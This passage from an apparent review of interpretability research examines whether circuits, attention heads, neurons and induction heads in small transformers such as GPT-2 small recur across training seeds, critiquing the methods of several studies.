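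The disagreement matters for universality because the description of an algorithm determines what counts as a difference between seeds. Stander and colleagues found coset circuits that behaved identically but used different representations in different runs. The matrix account would count these as different circuits. Some of the variation Chughtai and colleagues observed may therefore come from their description rather than the networks, although Stander and colleagues also found a variety of circuits.

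### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition shows how hard it can be to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. The networks represent each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59.

What Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points and works out which "slice" of the circle contains it. The two algorithms give each possible answer c these scores:

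- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas normally give the highest score to the right answer. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. If a and b are almost opposite, the midpoint is near the centre and the signal nearly disappears. The network therefore uses several circles with different values of w, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. The pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three.

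Two measurements distinguished the networks. One compares how the score for an answer changes when each input's vector changes slightly. The effects of the two inputs are similar if the network adds the vectors, but generally not if it multiplies their coordinates. Their average similarity was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. The other measures how much the scores for correct answers vary among input pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to their overall variation. This ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network, as the formulas would suggest.

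The clock and pizza networks seem to be a clear case of equal behaviour with different algorithms, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the seed because their architectures also differed. The clock network had ordinary attention, while the pizza network had constant attention weights.

More recent work disputes that the algorithms are different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, despite differences between their neurons. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped all the neurons that respond at the same frequency instead of studying them one by one. In both networks, a group's activity formed the same flat disc, with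 two dimensions explaining over 99% of its variance. The "clock" neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which Zhong and colleagues had regarded as a mark of the pizza algorithm. After comparing 703 trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that ordinary and constant attention lead to the same algorithm, and that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

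They make a good case that the networks have more in common than the two names suggest. But the networks still got very different results on the original measurements, so they differ in some way that affects the output. Whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes. The same is true of GPT-2 small. Two replicas might both find the repeated name and suppress it, which is the same algorithm at one level, but represent that name in different ways.

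## How similar heads and neurons are across retrainings

Before looking for a particular circuit in a retrained model, researchers can check whether the attention heads and neurons that make up circuits have counterparts there. Bali and colleagues found that heads match well in some layers and less well in others. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few per cent of neurons have a close counterpart.

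### Matching heads by where they look

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and Adam or AdamW, with 50 seeds for each. The other two were the GPT-2 small configurations, with five replicas each.

Since head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, they matched heads by attention pattern instead. On a given prompt, a head's attention weights Aᵢⱼ form a table with a row for each token and a column for each token it could attend to. The tables of two models refer to the same tokens, so a researcher can compare them entry by entry. To find the stability of a head in one model, Bali and colleagues used this procedure:

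1. Run that model and another replica on the same prompt. Compute the cosine similarity between the head's table and the table of each head in the same layer of the replica. For tables with entries aₖ and bₖ, this is Σaₖbₖ / (√Σaₖ² · √Σbₖ²), which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no overlap.
2. Average each similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best-matching head.
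4. Do the same for every other replica and average the results.

Suppose the models have three heads per layer, and there are only two prompts. A head in layer 5 of replica A might have these similarities to the heads in replica B:

| Head in replica B | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5.1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 5.2 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The best match is 5.1, at 0.88. If the best match in replica C has an average of 0.64, the head's stability is (0.88 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.76.

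Several heads can have the same best match, so the score does not show whether two models have the same number of heads of a given kind. If replica A had four heads that attend to the previous token and replica B had one, all four could score close to 1.

### The dip in the middle layers

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLPs, trained with Adam, average stability was 1.0 in layer 0 but about 0.70 in layer 4. (These are layers 1 and 5 in the paper's numbering, which starts at one.) Stability was higher again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in models with more layers.

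Bali and colleagues show the scores for the GPT-2 small replicas only in graphs, but the least stable layer was again near the middle. In the 8- and 12-layer models, it was 40% to 80% of the way up, or somewhere in layers 4 to 8 of GPT-2 small. Part of the published indirect-object circuit is in that range.

Another comparison let each head match any head in any layer of the other model. The scores rose slightly because each head had more candidates, but most best matches were still in the same layer. Heads from the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did. A head's depth is therefore fairly reproducible, even though its number within the layer is not.

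Some of the dip may come from how the score works. Bali and colleagues compared heads within a single model and found that those in early and late layers resembled their neighbours, while those in the middle layers were the most distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, a similar head in another model has eight good matches, compared with at most one if they all differ. Layers with redundant heads will therefore score higher, even if what the heads do is equally consistent between models in every layer. The perfect score in layer 0 could partly reflect very simple patterns, such as attending evenly to every token so far.

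The number of candidates also matters, because the best of 16 random matches tends to be better than the best of 8. The gap between the most and least stable layers was somewhat smaller in the 16-head models.

It is also hard to judge how bad a score of 0.70 is, because the paper has no baseline for unrelated heads. For comparison, consider one head that always attends to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

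√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

The formula gives a similarity of 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. A score of 0.70 would therefore mean little on a very short prompt, but most of the 100 prompts were probably long enough for that score to indicate real resemblance. The formula may also partly explain why stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues attribute the fall to more varied interactions between tokens, but the similarity between these two patterns falls with length even though neither head changes.

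### The effect of weight decay

AdamW clearly increased stability in all the models without MLPs and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs. The gains were small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity was nearly the same with either optimiser, so a training choice that barely affects perplexity can change how reproducible a model's heads appear.

The AdamW runs had a weight decay of 0.1 and the Adam runs had none. For GPT-2 small, Bali and colleagues also list different learning rates, 0.0001 with AdamW and 0.00005 with Adam, so the ten replicas cannot isolate the effect of weight decay. The 8-layer result is better evidence about that effect because the smaller models had the same learning rate with both optimisers.

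Bali and colleagues suspected that the growth of weights during training makes heads less stable. They found that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, the correlation was −0.51 with Adam and −0.82 with AdamW. The Adam result is weak evidence, since 12 unrelated pairs of numbers would correlate at least that strongly about 9% of the time. AdamW also reduced the size of the heads' outputs, which is consistent with their explanation.

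Some of the gain from AdamW may instead come from smaller query weights, which tend to make attention more even, and even patterns look alike. Suppose one head scores the first of two tokens s points higher than the second, and another head does the reverse. The cosine similarity between their attention patterns is 1/cosh(s), which is 0.04 when s = 4 and 0.65 when s = 1. Dividing both heads' query weights by four would therefore make the patterns look much more similar, although each head would still attend most to a different token. The stability score cannot distinguish this effect from real similarity in what the heads do.

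### The residual stream

If heads differ between replicas, it may seem surprising that the models make such similar predictions. Bali and colleagues looked for an explanation in the residual stream, which they compared using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA builds a table of how similar the stream is for every pair of inputs. It then measures the agreement between the two models' tables:

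CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

K and L are the two tables after centring, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Rotating one model's stream does not change its table, so two models can score 1 even if they represent the same information in different directions.

The residual stream was more stable than the attention heads across configurations, and the choice of optimiser made no major difference to it. This makes sense if replicas divide similar computations differently among their heads, since each layer sums its heads' outputs.

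The comparison is only suggestive, because the two scores are on different scales. If the residual stream had a CKA of 0.9 and the heads had a stability of 0.7, the difference of 0.2 would not measure how much more reproducible the stream is. Some agreement between the residual streams was also inevitable, because they carry information from the input embeddings and the inputs were identical.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) provides some further evidence that a model's overall organisation is easier to reproduce than its details. It maps the susceptibilities of all the heads in a language model (how the heads respond to small shifts in the data) for four training seeds. The maps had very similar large-scale structure, but they also differed in ways the researchers did not explain.

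### What similar attention patterns leave out

To find out whether unstable heads matter, Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. They correlated this rise with the heads' stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative in later layers, meaning that the less stable heads there mattered more. They suggest that the most critical components may be the hardest to replicate.

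This is weak evidence for such a worrying claim. Each correlation is calculated across the 12 heads of a single layer, so it would have to be stronger than about ±0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. Setting outputs to zero is also a crude form of ablation, and it gave Wang and colleagues noisy results on the original model. In their summary for general readers, Bali and colleagues limit the claim to "some deeper layers".

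A bigger problem, which Trott raised, is that a head's attention pattern is not enough to establish its function. Many heads direct most of their attention to the first token, even when it has little to do with the rest of the text. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a sign that some heads may be inactive.

Gurnee and colleagues describe how attention to the first token can work as an off switch for a head. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so any weight on the first token is unavailable for the others. In a Stanford replica of GPT-2 medium, the next model up from GPT-2 small, the median head copied 19.4 times less from the first token than from other tokens on average. Some neurons seem to control this switch. When they removed one layer 4 neuron's contribution to the input of head 5.0, the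 head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

Two heads with unrelated functions could therefore match almost perfectly on prompts where both are inactive. Bali and colleagues used 100 ChatGPT-written prompts, including the openings of stories, recipes, interviews and computer programs. Researchers at Anthropic have pointed out on the Transformer Circuits Thread that heads can behave quite differently on broad text than on specific datasets. For example, a head that copies names in indirect-object sentences might do nothing distinctive on most of the 100 prompts.

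Bali and colleagues concluded that circuits are less universal than the models' similar performance suggests. Their results make this plausible, but the researchers did not test induction, indirect-object identification or any other named circuit. A head with a high stability score might do a different job in another replica, and a head with a low score might still have a counterpart that does the same job on the relevant prompts. For indirect-object identification, the interchange interventions of He and colleagues are more direct evidence, because they test whether a head's output changes the answer.

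### Universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons across the five Stanford replicas of GPT-2 small. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens from the Pile, then looked for pairs of neurons in different models that were active on the same tokens. For each neuron i in a reference model, they did the following:

1. Find the highest correlation between its activations and those of any neuron in another replica.
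2. Replace the neurons in each layer of that replica with random mixtures of them, and find the highest correlation again.
3. Subtract the second correlation from the first.
4. Average the difference over the other four replicas.

They called this difference the excess correlation, and counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best match averages 0.8, and whose best match among the random mixtures averages 0.2, has an excess of 0.6 and counts as universal.

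The random mixtures are a useful baseline because they carry essentially the same information as the real neurons, but no single mixture has a special role. If individual neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions in a layer's activations, the two correlations would be about equal. The subtraction also corrects for the number of candidates in each search, which is 36,864. The stability score for heads has no such correction.

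In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons (about 1,530 of 36,864) were universal. The share was about 1.3% in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and 1.26% in Pythia-160m. As with heads, the best matches tended to be at similar depths. In GPT-2 medium, a neuron that had a good match in one replica usually had one in the others.

Gurnee and colleagues could not explain why GPT-2 small had so many more universal neurons. They suggested that the share may fall as models grow, but Pythia-160m has as many neurons as GPT-2 small. Dropout doesn't seem to explain it either, since they list a rate of 0.1 for both sizes of GPT-2. The figure for GPT-2 medium may also be unreliable. Its reference model was the one trained with seed 21, which Michaelov and colleagues left out of their study because of a known problem.

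### What the universal neurons do

Most universal neurons are inactive on most text but occasionally activate strongly, as one would expect if each responds to something specific. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families using several hundred automatic tests. Most of their examples come from the 24-layer GPT-2 medium.

| Family | What the neurons respond to or do | Where they are |
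|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Respond to one word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | Respond to one letter and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it (found for 18 of 26 letters) | A kind of unigram neuron |
| Previous-token | Respond to the token before the current one | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | Respond to how far into the text the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
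| Syntax | Respond to features such as negation or plurals | Throughout |
| Context | Respond to a topic or type of text, such as places in Canada | Not specified |
| Prediction | Raise the probability of a set of tokens, such as years | Increasingly common after the halfway point |
| Suppression | Lower the probability of such a set | Mostly the last layers |

Replicas can also have similar proportions of the last two families at each depth, even when most individual neurons have no close match. Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to measure how every neuron affects the output vocabulary. In all five replicas of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network until near the end, where suppression neurons became the more common type. Five Pythia models of different sizes had largely the same pattern.

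Some types of neuron are rarer. In the reference replica of GPT-2 small, as in the medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found a pair of neurons with opposite effects on the model's confidence. One writes a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that barely affects the logits. The model rescales the stream before computing its prediction, so this vector shrinks everything else in the stream. This makes the token probabilities more even but hardly changes their ranking.

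### What a low share implies

The 96% of GPT-2 small's neurons that don't count as universal may not do anything unique to one training run. Suppose two neurons in one replica track uncorrelated quantities x and y, which vary by the same amount. In another replica, two neurons might track (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Later layers could recover x and y equally well from either pair, but the correlation between a neuron in one pair and a neuron in the other would be at most 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the second replica spread each quantity evenly over four neurons, the highest correlation would be 0.5, and the excess would also be lower. None of the neurons would count as universal, even though the two models represented the same information.

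Gurnee and colleagues reasonably conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. The particular MLP neurons in an original model's circuit are therefore unlikely to have one-to-one counterparts in a retrained model, though the MLPs as a whole may still do the same work. Even a high correlation between two neurons doesn't prove that they have the same function, because it measures whether they are active at the same times, not how later layers use their output.

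The threshold also has a large effect on the share. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment on the same five replicas at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. These are the percentages of neurons that passed three different thresholds:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
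| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At 300,000 steps, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the share of universal neurons almost five times as large. The shares at the 0.5 threshold are higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found, probably because Nandan and colleagues compared models in pairs. A neuron could count as universal in a comparison with one replica even if its average match across all four was not good.

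Most universal neurons appeared early in training. More than 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and the figure was above 90% in layers 10 and 11. It was lowest in layers 2 to 5, so the middle layers are somewhat less of a weak point for neurons than for heads.

Nandan and colleagues also removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Removing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer, while removing all the others had little effect. Taken literally, the second result would mean that GPT-2 small can do without about 94% of its neurons, which is surprising enough to need replication. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, which alone might make removing them more disruptive.

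### Features instead of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues proposed repeating their comparison with a better unit than the neuron. The usual candidate is a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. If two replicas store the same features but mix them differently across neurons, their dictionaries might match even though their neurons do not.

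The dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn also depend on a random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of a single model, Llama 3 8B. With a dictionary of 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Finding the same overlap between two replicas of GPT-2 small would therefore not show that the replicas differed.

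The problem also arises in GPT-2 small, though how severe it is depends on the method. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained dictionaries with different seeds on one set of GPT-2 small weights. On one measure of agreement between seeds, where 1 is a perfect match, five types of autoencoder scored from 0.64 to 0.86 with the smallest dictionaries and about 32 active features per token.

The features that fail to reappear may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found across several models that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. Individual unstable features have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Groups of them can still span a subspace that reappears with each seed, even though the autoencoder divides it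 into different features each time. This is the same situation as with the two pairs of neurons above, but within a single model.

No published study seems to compare sparse-autoencoder features across GPT-2 small replicas. Such a study would need several autoencoders per replica to check whether features differ more between replicas than between autoencoders trained on the same replica. Another option would be to fit one dictionary to all the replicas, as *SharedSAE* (2026) does for different language models, and see which features are active in each.

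## Induction heads

Researchers have searched more models for induction heads than for any other part of a published circuit. Language models with at least two layers seem to form them reliably, usually early in training. It is much less clear whether they appear in the same layers across separate training runs, and there is good evidence that they are not the same heads. Most of this evidence comes from models that differ from GPT-2 small in size or design.

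### How the circuit works

When a text contains the tokens A B and later reaches A again, an induction circuit predicts B. This works for any A and B, even a pair that never occurred in the training text, because it relies on a match within the text instead of a memorised phrase. The two heads divide the work as follows:

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends one position back, to A, and writes a vector to the residual stream that means "preceded by A".
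2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token. The query matches the key at B, because that key now includes "preceded by A". The head therefore attends to B and copies it, which raises B's logit.

In the original GPT-2 small, head 4.11 is a previous-token head and head 5.5 is an induction head. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines the connection between them.

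The circuit normally needs two layers because the induction head's key depends on two tokens, the one at that position and the one before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key at position j − 1:

σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. This change does the previous-token head's job in advance, so one layer should be enough. One-layer models with this change learned to make much better use of earlier text, while ordinary one-layer models did not.

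Stanford's modified attention calculation could affect this circuit. Suppose an induction head in layer 5 gives the matching position a score of 12 and each of 127 other positions a score of 0. Its attention weight on the match is e¹² / (e¹² + 127), or 0.999. With the same query and key weights, a Stanford replica would divide the score by 6, and the attention weight would fall to e² / (e² + 127), or about 0.05. Larger query and key weights can offset this, but training might instead favour induction heads in earlier layers, which would be an effect of the training recipe rather than the random seed.

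The two-step description also leaves out some of what induction heads do. In one small model, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* found that a first, narrow hypothesis about the heads explained only 35% of the loss, while a somewhat more general one explained 89%. The heads used information from several paths through the model, not just from previous-token heads and the token embeddings. Two replicas could therefore both have induction heads that receive their information through different paths.

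### The repeated-token test

The standard test uses a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of itself. Random tokens have no grammar or familiar phrases, so the repetition is the only useful clue to what comes next.

Fittschen and colleagues used 16 such sequences, each with 128 tokens before the copy began. For every head, they measured the prefix-matching score, which is the average attention from a token in the copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. Heads in an untrained model scored about 0.006, and they counted any head above 0.3 as an induction head. They counted a head as a previous-token head if its average attention to the preceding token was above 0.5.

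The score covers only the attention half of Olsson and colleagues' definition. They also require copying, which means that the head's output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. A head that attends to the right token without copying it would pass the attention test but would not be an induction head.

Induction heads with high scores can also differ from each other. The original GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and it isn't obvious why it has both. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) suggests that some induction heads respond to a short match and others only to a longer one, and reports further analysis that supports this. Both kinds would score well on the standard test, because almost every token in the copy comes after a long match. To tell them apart in a replica, a researcher would have to vary the length of the repeated passage.

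The same study estimates that at least 90% of the heads in the original model have several unrelated roles. Passing the test therefore shows only one thing a head does, and its counterpart in a replica might have quite different additional roles.

In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda ran the repeated-token test on about 40 open-source models and mapped each model's scores by layer and head number. Head numbers are arbitrary, so only the layers can be compared across maps. Nanda didn't measure how closely the maps agree, so they don't provide an estimate of how much induction heads vary with the training seed.

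### Whether the heads form at all

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers of different sizes, some of them trained on different text. Induction heads formed in models of every size with more than one layer. Each model had its own initial weights, although the study was not designed to compare seeds. Since the heads also formed across different sizes and training texts, they are unlikely to depend on a particular set of initial weights.

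Smaller studies that did vary the seed also found induction heads. They formed in all three of the randomly initialised models that Fittschen and colleagues compared. *Embryology of a Language Model* reports previous-token heads in layer 0 and induction heads in layer 1 for all four runs of a small two-layer model.

It would therefore be very surprising if a successfully trained replica of GPT-2 small had no induction heads. But Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour, so replicas that all have them may still connect their heads in different ways.

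### When they form

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear abruptly, and that the models' use of context improves at the same time. They measured this by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed about the same. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 49% more probability with the longer context.

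The change produces a visible bump in the loss curve. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing the repeated name "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of a large model's ability to learn from context. Their evidence is strong for small models without MLPs, where removing these heads eliminated almost all of the improvement from longer context. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational and comes from as few as 15 checkpoints. The heads and the improvement could both result from something else that happens at the same point in training, such as the model learning to combine layers. The heads appeared within a short period of training, whether or not the proposal is correct.

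Trott measured timing across seeds more directly, though only for previous-token heads. The study covered nine seeds each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and used ten English stories as test material. The score for a head on a passage of n tokens is its average attention to the preceding token:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋₁

For each model at each checkpoint, Trott took the highest score of any head. This score rose sharply between steps 512 and 2,000 in models of every size. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance across all sizes and seeds. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher scores.

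The trajectories of two seeds of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99. A correlation this high is easy to reach, because any two curves that stay low, rise around the same checkpoint and then stay high will be strongly correlated. The early Pythia checkpoints are also widely spaced, with none between steps 512 and 1,000, so Trott's analysis could miss differences of several hundred steps between seeds. Still, the result rules out large differences, such as one seed forming previous-token heads ten times later than another.

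The timing varies more when the training recipe changes. In the runs that Fittschen and colleagues started from random weights, induction heads formed after about 15 to 30 million words, or roughly 21 to 42 million tokens. That is about a hundredth of the number in the earlier study by Olsson and colleagues. But Fittschen and colleagues used small batches of 16,384 tokens, so their runs had taken about 1,300 to 2,600 steps. Trott found previous-token heads in Pythia after a similar number of steps, by which point it had processed around 2 billion tokens. The number of updates may matter more than the amount of text, but these recipes differ in too many ways to be sure.

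The Stanford checkpoints could help show whether the timing of induction heads depends on the number of tokens or the number of steps. Each Stanford step processed 524,288 tokens, so the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens corresponds to steps 4,800 to 9,500. If the timing depends on steps instead, induction heads might appear by about step 2,600. The comparison would be imperfect because the learning rate probably kept rising until step 4,000. But with five seeds, a researcher could at least measure how much the timing varies within GPT-2 small's architecture.

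### Whether they form in the same layers

An induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head it reads from. In a two-layer model, this leaves only one possible arrangement, so the agreement among the four *Embryology* runs provides no evidence about depth. GPT-2 small's 12 layers allow many arrangements.

In the original GPT-2 small, previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 are in adjacent layers near the middle of the model. One of the models that Fittschen and colleagues trained on English has previous-token heads 1.8 and 4.9, and induction heads 4.2, 5.8, 7.1 and 8.6. Both models have an induction head in layer 5, but this could easily be a coincidence because the second model has induction heads in four layers.

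The two models also locate the previous token differently. Fittschen and colleagues used rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Their previous-token heads had almost the same query and key for every token, and the rotation made the attention score highest at a distance of one. GPT-2 instead adds a vector for each position at the input, so its heads must find the previous token in some other way. Similar depths in the two models would therefore not mean that their circuits were identical.

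Trott's Pythia results suggest that a head's depth varies with the seed. The strongest previous-token heads formed at a consistent time, but their positions varied considerably between seeds and even more between model sizes. Depth was consistent only to a limited extent. On average, later layers attended less to the previous token, with some evidence of a peak near the middle. When Trott used a different measure, based on the ratio of attention to the previous token and attention to the current one, the timing results were essentially the same but the positional results changed.

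Fittschen and colleagues did not report whether the induction heads in their three runs from random weights were in the same layers. The runs had 12 induction heads between them and shared none, but this reveals little about depth. Suppose each run had four, placed at random within a fixed range of layers. The probability that no two runs would share a head is:

| Range of layers | Heads available | Probability of no overlap |
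|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 4 | 48 | 33% |
| 12 | 144 | 71% |

The result is therefore mild evidence against induction heads forming in the same two layers in all three runs. It is compatible with the heads forming within a band of four layers, or being equally likely to form in any layer.

Bali and colleagues found that most heads in their GPT-2 small replicas most closely matched a head in the same layer of another replica, but the matches were weakest near the middle of the model, where the original has its induction heads. They did not identify which heads performed induction. A replica's induction heads may well be in roughly the same part of the model as the original's, but no one seems to have published how often they are in the same layer.

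### Whether they are the same heads

The evidence that the individual heads differ is much better. The three runs had no induction heads in common, even though their layers started from the same random weights and the runs differed only in token embeddings, data order and tokenisers.

This result did not depend on the 0.3 threshold. When the researchers compared the prefix-matching scores of all 144 heads without a threshold, the average correlation between runs was 0.01, so a head's score in one run was essentially no help in predicting its score in another.

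Previous-token heads overlapped slightly between runs. The three runs had ten between them, none of which appeared in all three, and the average Jaccard overlap was 0.14, which implies that two runs typically shared about one of their roughly four previous-token heads. If the heads had been placed at random among all 144, two runs would share only about 0.13 on average. The shared initial weights may have given some heads an advantage, or previous-token heads may be concentrated in a few layers, which would make chance overlap more likely.

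These models are not replicas of GPT-2 small. Besides the rotary embeddings, they had a different type of MLP and far less training. Their longest runs used 300 million words, about a twentieth of the text used for the least-trained GPT-2 replicas. Still, even a full replica probably wouldn't reproduce the original's head numbers, because those numbers are arbitrary.

The positions did recur when the runs inherited a working circuit from a parent model trained on English. Fittschen and colleagues got a similar result with a parent trained on sequences of part-of-speech tags, where the overlap was 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the English parent. In both cases, the induction heads shared by all three runs were exactly those of the parent.

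A third parent model, used as a control, had learned to match brackets in an artificial language and had no induction circuit to pass on. When the researchers retrained it on English, the three runs formed induction heads in 19 different positions, with an overlap of only 0.03. Earlier training therefore fixes the positions only if the parent already has the circuit. If two models have induction heads in the same positions, most likely one descends from the other or both share a trained ancestor.

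The parent's exact weights were not essential either, since heads with quite different weights can evidently perform the same function. Fittschen and colleagues wrote an induction circuit by hand into an otherwise random model, using a few statistics measured in the English parent. After 30 million words of training, this model had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for a model that inherited all of the parent's layers and 88.4 for one that started from random weights.

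A study of a much smaller model suggests why the positions vary. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model without MLPs to label an image by matching it to one of two labelled examples. Any one of the eight heads in the second layer could learn the task when the researchers disabled the other seven throughout training, though some took longer. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest induction head when all eight trained together. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may in effect be racing to reduce the loss.

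If something similar happens in GPT-2 small, many heads could become induction heads, and small differences early in training could determine which ones do. The initial weights might favour certain heads without determining the outcome, because the data and embeddings also affect how quickly each head improves.

### How many heads share the work

Singh and colleagues trained a small model that ended with several induction heads, although one would have been enough. Keeping only the strongest gave about 98% accuracy, and so did removing only that head. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. The connections were also redundant, since each of the three previous-token heads could support at least one of the strongest induction heads on its own.

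He and colleagues found signs of similar redundancy in all ten runs of Pythia-160m. Their prompts were sequences of random words in which a pair A B occurred twice before a final A. In a second version of each prompt, they replaced B with C. They then swapped heads' activations at the last token for those from the second version, and searched for the smallest set of heads for which this made the model prefer C to B on more than 90% of prompts.

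In four of the ten runs, the smallest set the search found had 12 heads. In the other six, it found no set within its limit of 12 heads. The best single head succeeded on 1% to 17% of prompts across runs, yet all ten models preferred the right word at least 98.9% of the time. For the other three tasks, the same method usually found sets of one to five heads.

These models must have some mechanism for the task. The two prompts end with the same token at the same position, so only attention heads can bring information about B or C there. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads at that position with those from the other prompt must reproduce the other prompt's answer, so some set of heads is sufficient. The only open question is how many heads are needed.

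A simple example shows how a large number can arise. Suppose 20 heads all copy B, and each adds 0.5 to the logit of the word it copies. Swapping one head to copy C leaves B ahead by 19 heads to one. C wins only after 11 heads have been swapped, so swapping ten or fewer would fail, even though all 20 heads contribute equally.

Some of the 12 heads found in some Pythia runs may be later heads that use the induction heads' output, rather than induction heads themselves. Also, if C appears nowhere in the first prompt, a model could favour B simply because B has already appeared, regardless of whether it followed A. Heads that favour any earlier word would then contribute to the result along with true induction heads. Including C elsewhere in the prompt would make the test stricter.

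The search considered only combinations of the 24 heads with the largest individual effects, so it could have missed a smaller set. The difference between the runs with 12 heads and those with more than 12 therefore deserves little weight. The figures for single heads cover all 144, and they show that no single head is close to sufficient in any of the ten runs.

He and colleagues tested the original GPT-2 small and its Stanford replicas only on indirect-object identification, not on this task. There also seems to be no published comparison of the replicas' scores on the repeated-token test. Making one would only require running a few random sequences through six small models that anyone can download. It would show whether the replicas' induction heads tend to be in layer 5, as two of the original's are.

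## The indirect-object identification circuit

Of the four behaviours, indirect-object identification has had the most direct test on retrained models. He and colleagues ran the same interventions on the original GPT-2 small and the five Stanford replicas. Intervening on two attention heads is enough to switch the answer in every replica, while the original needs three, and all six models have at least one of these heads in layer 8. The test covers only the later stages of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in the original.

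### How the original finds the name

Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the example again. The right answer is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. Different heads do this at different words:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
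2. At "went", previous-token heads record that the word before was "John". Induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went", which gives the model another route to the same information.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads recorded there. This changes the queries of later heads, so that they attend less to "John".
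4. Name mover heads, also at "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.

Negative name mover heads counteract the ordinary name mover heads by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. Backup name mover heads contribute little until the ordinary ones are removed.

| Class | Heads in the original | Where they act | Circuit's logit difference without the class |
|---|---|---|---|
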